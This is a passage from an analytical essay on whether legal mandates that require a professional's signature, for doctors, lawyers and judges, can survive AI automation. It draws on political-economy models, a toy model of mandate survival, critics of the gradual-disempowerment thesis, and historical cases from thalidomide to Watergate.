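Legislative procedure protects old laws too. The political scientist George Tsebelis calls anyone whose agreement a change requires a veto player, and American federal law has many of them, including two chambers, their committees and the president. A bill to abolish doctors' monopoly on prescribing would face the same obstacles that stopped Cicero's bills in Idaho and Iowa. However, these obstacles protect only a law's wording. Jacob Hacker, another political scientist, calls it "drift" when a law stays the same but the world changes until the law no longer does its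 job. A rule that a doctor must approve each insurance refusal can drift when software cuts the time for each approval to a second. Opponents then don't need to repeal the rule, and veto players can block an amendment that would make it effective again. A state can also bypass the veto players, as Utah did when it suspended its rule by contract.

### Commitments and conventions

Governments sometimes keep promises because breaking them would scare off people they will need again. In 1989, Douglass North and Barry Weingast described the best-known case. English kings had often forced people to lend to them, and in 1672 Charles II suspended payments to his creditors. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament controlled the Crown's finances, and many of its members came from the classes that lent money. Lenders trusted the new arrangement, and government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688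 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14 percent in 1693 to 3 percent in the 1730s. Later historians have questioned how much of that fall the revolution caused, because British rates stayed high and unstable for decades.

*Why do elites extend property rights* (2024) makes a similar argument. In its model, an elite gives other groups secure property out of self-interest, because people who fear confiscation don't invest. Medical training is also an investment. Suppose it costs a student $400,000, including lost pay, and the licence then brings an extra $60,000 a year. If the signature law has a chance *h* of being repealed each year, the extra pay lasts 1/*h* years on average, so training pays only if *h* is below 15 percent. A state that wants new doctors must therefore convince students that their licence will keep its value.

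This reply is strong while doctors are scarce, but it weakens as AI improves. English kings needed new loans for every war, whereas a state that expects software to treat its patients has less reason to reassure medical students that the mandate will last. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to stop investing in a skill once they expect it to be automated. Students who doubt the mandate will train for something else, and the resulting shortage of doctors will strengthen the argument for letting AI do the work.

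Gillian Hadfield and Weingast offer a different explanation in *What Is Law?* (2012), which examines how rules can hold without a central enforcer. In their model, a seller may cheat buyers. One buyer's boycott costs the seller little, but a joint boycott can deter cheating. The buyers need a shared public standard of what counts as cheating so that each can expect the others to join. On this account, a law lasts because people expect each other to act on it, and the people it protects need not be strong.

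Signature requirements last partly because each party expects the others to enforce them. Lenders reject a deed without a notary's stamp because they expect the county, the title insurer and the next buyer to reject it too. The stamp has survived even though notaries have almost no political power. But expectations can change quickly. If a large insurer and a national pharmacy chain began to accept prescriptions from software, others would have less reason to refuse them.

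Weingast's earlier model, from 1997, is less comforting. A ruler needs the support of at least one of two groups, and can exploit one as long as the other puts up with it. The ruler has to respect the rules only if both groups would resist an abuse against either. A state can suspend licensing laws for one profession at a time, and the other professions may gain by staying out of the dispute, as Korean nurses did during the doctors' walkout.

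Research on politics among elites also suggests that laws mostly protect people who already share in power. *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy* (2016) models rulers who hold elections and respect the results even though the citizens pose no threat, because elections are a good way for the rulers to share power among themselves. *Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008) starts from a leader's need for supporters who trust him. Meng (2019), in *Accessing the state*, argues that institutions constrain a dictator only when they give other members of the elite real access to the state. By that standard, a medical board that can block an AI pilot program protects doctors much better than one that can only comment on it.

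### A mandate that pays for its own defence

A toy model with invented numbers helps to weigh these forces. A mandate stands while

*c* + *kR* > *S*,

where *S* is the gain from dropping it, *c* is the profession's independent power, such as its votes and its ability to strike, *R* is the income the mandate brings and *k* is how far that income buys influence. The units are arbitrary. Let *c* be 2, *k* be 0.5 and *R* be 10. The mandate then survives until *S* reaches 7. If the state suspends it and *R* falls to 0, it comes back only if *S* is below 2.

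| Situation | Income *R* | The mandate stands or returns if *S* is below |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 10 | 7 |
| In force, but employers need few signers and pay them less | 4 | 4 |
| Suspended | 0 | 2 |

So the circularity objection is partly wrong. When *S* is between 2 and 7, the mandate gives the profession enough power to keep it in force, which the profession would lack without it. But whether a state has the mandate then depends on its history. Suppose that *S* is 5 in two neighbouring states with the same software and the same public opinion. A state that has the mandate keeps it, and a state that has suspended it doesn't bring it back. If a pandemic pushes *S* up to 8 for a year and the legislature drops the mandate, it stays dropped when *S* returns to 5.

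Influence doesn't vanish overnight, since associations have savings and friends in the legislature. If the influence that income bought fades by 20 percent a year, then *n* years into a suspension the profession has

2 + 5 × 0.8ⁿ.

If *S* is 4, the mandate can still return after four years, when this quantity is about 4.05, but not after five. Utah's agreements last at most three years, and the pilots so far have reduced doctors' income only slightly, so by this estimate doctors there could still recover.

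The gain from dropping a mandate should really include *R*, because somebody pays that income. Write *E* for the other benefits of dropping it, such as faster service, and *j* for how far the people who gain turn that gain into pressure. Then

*S* = *j*(*R* + *E*).

If the gains go to scattered patients and *j* is 0.1, *E* has to reach 60 before the mandate falls, but if they go to a few companies and *j* is 0.5, *E* only has to reach 4. So whether the mandate survives may depend more on who collects the savings than on how good the software is.

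*S* also depends on how often signers refuse. British bills still need royal assent to become law, and no monarch has refused it since 1708. In an interview with Robert Wilbin, David Duvenaud, one of the *Gradual Disempowerment* team, asked how kings who once owned everything became figureheads. British monarchs lost their power but still sign bills and receive a public grant, which was more than £130 million in 2025–26. Nobody gains much by abolishing a signature that is never refused. A profession that approves everything could probably keep its mandate for a long time too, although employers have less reason than the British Treasury to pay well for a formality.

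The model simplifies by treating a profession as one actor, though senior doctors who own clinics may gain from AI while trainees lose. It also assumes that pressure alone decides the outcome, so legislators never change their minds because of evidence. Finally, it omits veto players, who can block changes to the law. If they add 1 to whichever side favors the current law, the mandate stands until *S* reaches 8 but, once suspended, returns only when *S* is below 1. Suspensions therefore become harder to obtain and to undo.

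Its most serious omission is that *c* can rise. A fatal error by an unsupervised system could turn voters against it, and with *c* at 6 the mandate would return even if *S* were 5. Something similar happened on the railways. American states repealed their full-crew laws in the 1960s and 1970s, and a federal crew rule followed in 2024, after several accidents. Meanwhile, the railway unions kept most of their remaining jobs through contracts, so their income never fell to zero. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. A profession without its mandate would not meet that test while its members could still vote, organise and persuade.

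### Critics of the disempowerment argument

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for describing a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He says they include feedback that speeds up the decline but leave out feedback that slows it. He expects people to organise against AI before it reaches its full abilities, because they will react to what they think is coming.

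Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023 and won contract terms that stop studios from treating AI as a writer or making writers use it. They had no licence or statute behind them, but studios still needed their work. The contract ran only until May 2026, so they would have to win those terms again with whatever power they had by then. Jedlička also lists lock-in among his mechanisms, but lock-in could preserve the suspension of a signature requirement as easily as the requirement itself.

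*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes its author calls very rough, doubts that all humans would lose power. If AI systems can't own anything, the income from their work goes to their owners, and the people who formally control the state keep that control. The author expects power to concentrate among a few owners, executives and officials, and thinks there will be time to respond as problems appear. This may be a good answer to the fear that humanity as a whole loses control, but it doesn't help a radiologist, who is more likely to lose power than to be among the few who gain it.

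*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes giving AI agents a legal identity through companies, answers the worry about people losing power by noting that they will still vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) replies in effect that people can keep voting rights and formal authority while actual power moves elsewhere. Each time an institution bypasses human judgment, people lose some of the expertise and standing they would need to contest the next decision. For example, doctors who approve refusals without reading them may lose the skill to spot a wrong one, and a law that restored their authority would not bring that skill back.

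Oil states offer a rough test of whether people can do well when their government doesn't need their work. Drago and Laine cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014 both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources. Child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that Oman's rulers provided welfare because of the threat of revolt. Drago and Laine object that a government could withdraw such concessions later, and that AI surveillance could remove the threat. That is possible, but Oman's rulers kept expanding services for four decades, which suggests that such concessions can last.

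Norway did better still. Drago and Laine credit its institutions, since it was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil. They cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with relatively strong democracies avoided this. This supports acting early. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI, urges governments to adopt it before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. In the toy model, too, a law passed while *S* is low has time to build up the income and allies that later defend it. The comparison with Norway is limited, because oil never replaced its police, soldiers and officials, who could still refuse an unlawful order.

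### Who gets the protection, and who pays for it

Even a permanent mandate would protect few people directly, because the four professions at the centre of the debate make up about 1.2 percent of American adults. Drago and Laine argue that powerful organisations care about ordinary people because those people bring in money through taxes or profits and can affect who stays in power, but a doctor's licence doesn't help a cashier do either.

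Licensing also raises prices for people it doesn't protect, such as the cashier. In a 2023 study of American states, Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas estimated that licensing an occupation raises its wages and reduces the number of people who work in it. They put the average loss at 12 percent of the total benefit that workers and consumers get from the occupation. Workers bore most of that loss because training takes time and money. Consumers bore 30 percent because they valued the licensed service more, but not enough to make up for its higher price.

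Tighter rules about who may do medical work have similar effects. Kleiner and three colleagues found in 2016 that stricter limits on nurse practitioners raised the price of a child's check-up by 3 to 16 percent and did not change infant deaths. But licensing has sometimes saved lives. When American states began to require licences for midwives in the early twentieth century, deaths of mothers fell by several percent, according to a 2020 study led by D. Mark Anderson. Licensing brought basic training to midwives, many of whom had none, whereas nurse practitioners already have graduate degrees.

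For the poorest people, access to legal help is a bigger problem than its price. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans get too little legal help, or none, for 92 percent of their serious civil legal problems. A rule that stops software from advising these people protects lawyers from competition for clients most lawyers never see.

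These costs would matter more if AI pushed down most people's wages, as Drago and Laine fear. A small group would then live on fees that the law makes everyone else pay from lower incomes. Voters would have more reason to drop the mandate, and the profession would have fewer allies to help defend it.

### Whether professionals have used their power for other people

The best argument that signature laws benefit people other than the signer is that a professional with the power to refuse can stop an abuse. In September 1960 an American company asked the Food and Drug Administration to approve thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. A drug could then go on sale after 60 days unless the agency objected. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer handling the application, repeatedly found it incomplete, which restarted the clock each time. The company complained to her superiors, who backed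 her. By late 1961 doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children, very few of them American. Unlike Allan McDonald before the Challenger launch, Kelsey was the official whose consent counted, and her managers did not go to somebody else for it.

Private professions have sometimes defended the public too. In March 2007 Pakistan's military ruler, Pervez Musharraf, suspended the country's chief justice, Iftikhar Chaudhry. Lawyers boycotted the courts and marched for him, and after Musharraf removed him a second time, they kept campaigning until a civilian government restored him in March 2009. The movement's success made the lawyers powerful, and some abused that power. In December 2019 a crowd of lawyers stormed a heart hospital in Lahore after a quarrel with its doctors, and patients died.

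Doctors in Myanmar led a strike after the army seized power in February 2021. The generals arrested many of them, cancelled licences and stayed in power, while patients lost much of their public health care. The doctors' work mattered to civilians, but the army cared much less about civilians than about its soldiers.

At other times professions have used their strength against the wider public. In 1949 the American Medical Association charged each member $25 to fight President Truman's plan for national health insurance, and the plan failed. In July 1962 doctors in the Canadian province of Saskatchewan struck for about three weeks against the first universal medical insurance in North America. The government kept the plan but let doctors practise partly outside it. In Germany, about 45 percent of doctors joined the Nazi Party, by the historian Michael Kater's count. Because only licensed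 doctors could practise, the remaining doctors took over the patients of Jewish doctors when the state cancelled their licences in 1938, which gave them a reason to accept the abuse.

These cases are a selection, and I know of no systematic count. But in those where professionals helped others by refusing, somebody outside the profession could usually act on the refusal. On 20 October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to fire Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead, and so did his deputy. The third man in line, Robert Bork, fired Cox that evening. As with the Thiokol fax, one willing person was enough to get around the refusals. But the resignations eventually worked because Nixon still needed the public and Congress. Voters and members of Congress were furious, and within two weeks the administration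 had named a new special prosecutor.

If professionals can protect other people mainly by alerting them, the signatures that matter most to citizens are those of people who work for the state. Kulveit and colleagues stress that governments depend on officials, police and soldiers who can refuse orders. Requiring a judge to sign search warrants protects anyone the police might suspect, and judges are paid the same whether or not they sign.

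Even so, that signature can become a formality. In a 2025 article in the Harvard Law Review, Miguel de Figueiredo, Brett Hashimoto and Dane Thorley examined more than 33,000 warrant reviews in Utah's electronic system. Judges approved about 98 percent of the applications. The median review took three minutes, and judges approved one warrant in ten within a minute of opening it. Many of the applications may have deserved approval, and police who expect a review have a reason to prepare a proper case. But if software drafted the applications and recommended decisions, a rule requiring a judge's signature would not by itself give suspects much more than a minute of the judge's attention.
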